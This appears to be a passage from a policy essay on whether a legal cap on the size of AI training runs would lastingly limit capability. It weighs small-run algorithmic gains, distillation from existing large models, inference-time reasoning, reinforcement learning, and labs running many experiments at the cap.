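One objection to the idea that a cap would have a lasting effect is that many improvements don't need large runs. The September 2026 experiment found a 15-fold gain over six years in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, not counting the switch to Transformers, post-training or synthetic data. A cap would also keep every run in the range where strict data filters and new optimizers help most.

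Labs under a cap could also use models that already exist. A government can forbid new runs above 10^24 FLOP more easily than it can remove from use a model already trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and developers could train smaller models on the larger model's outputs for years. A model trained under the cap can also reason for longer before it answers, which uses compute that a limit on training doesn't cover.

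Reinforcement learning is the biggest uncertainty. Forethought cites research in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, which suggests a cap would weaken this kind of training too. The effect would be hard to measure because the result also depends on how the model was pretrained.

A legal cap on the size of each training run doesn't limit a lab's total compute. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a company with 10^27 FLOP to use in a year could not put it all into one model, but it could do a thousand runs at the cap. Many of those runs could test new training recipes, and every improvement found this way would make the next model trained at the cap more capable.
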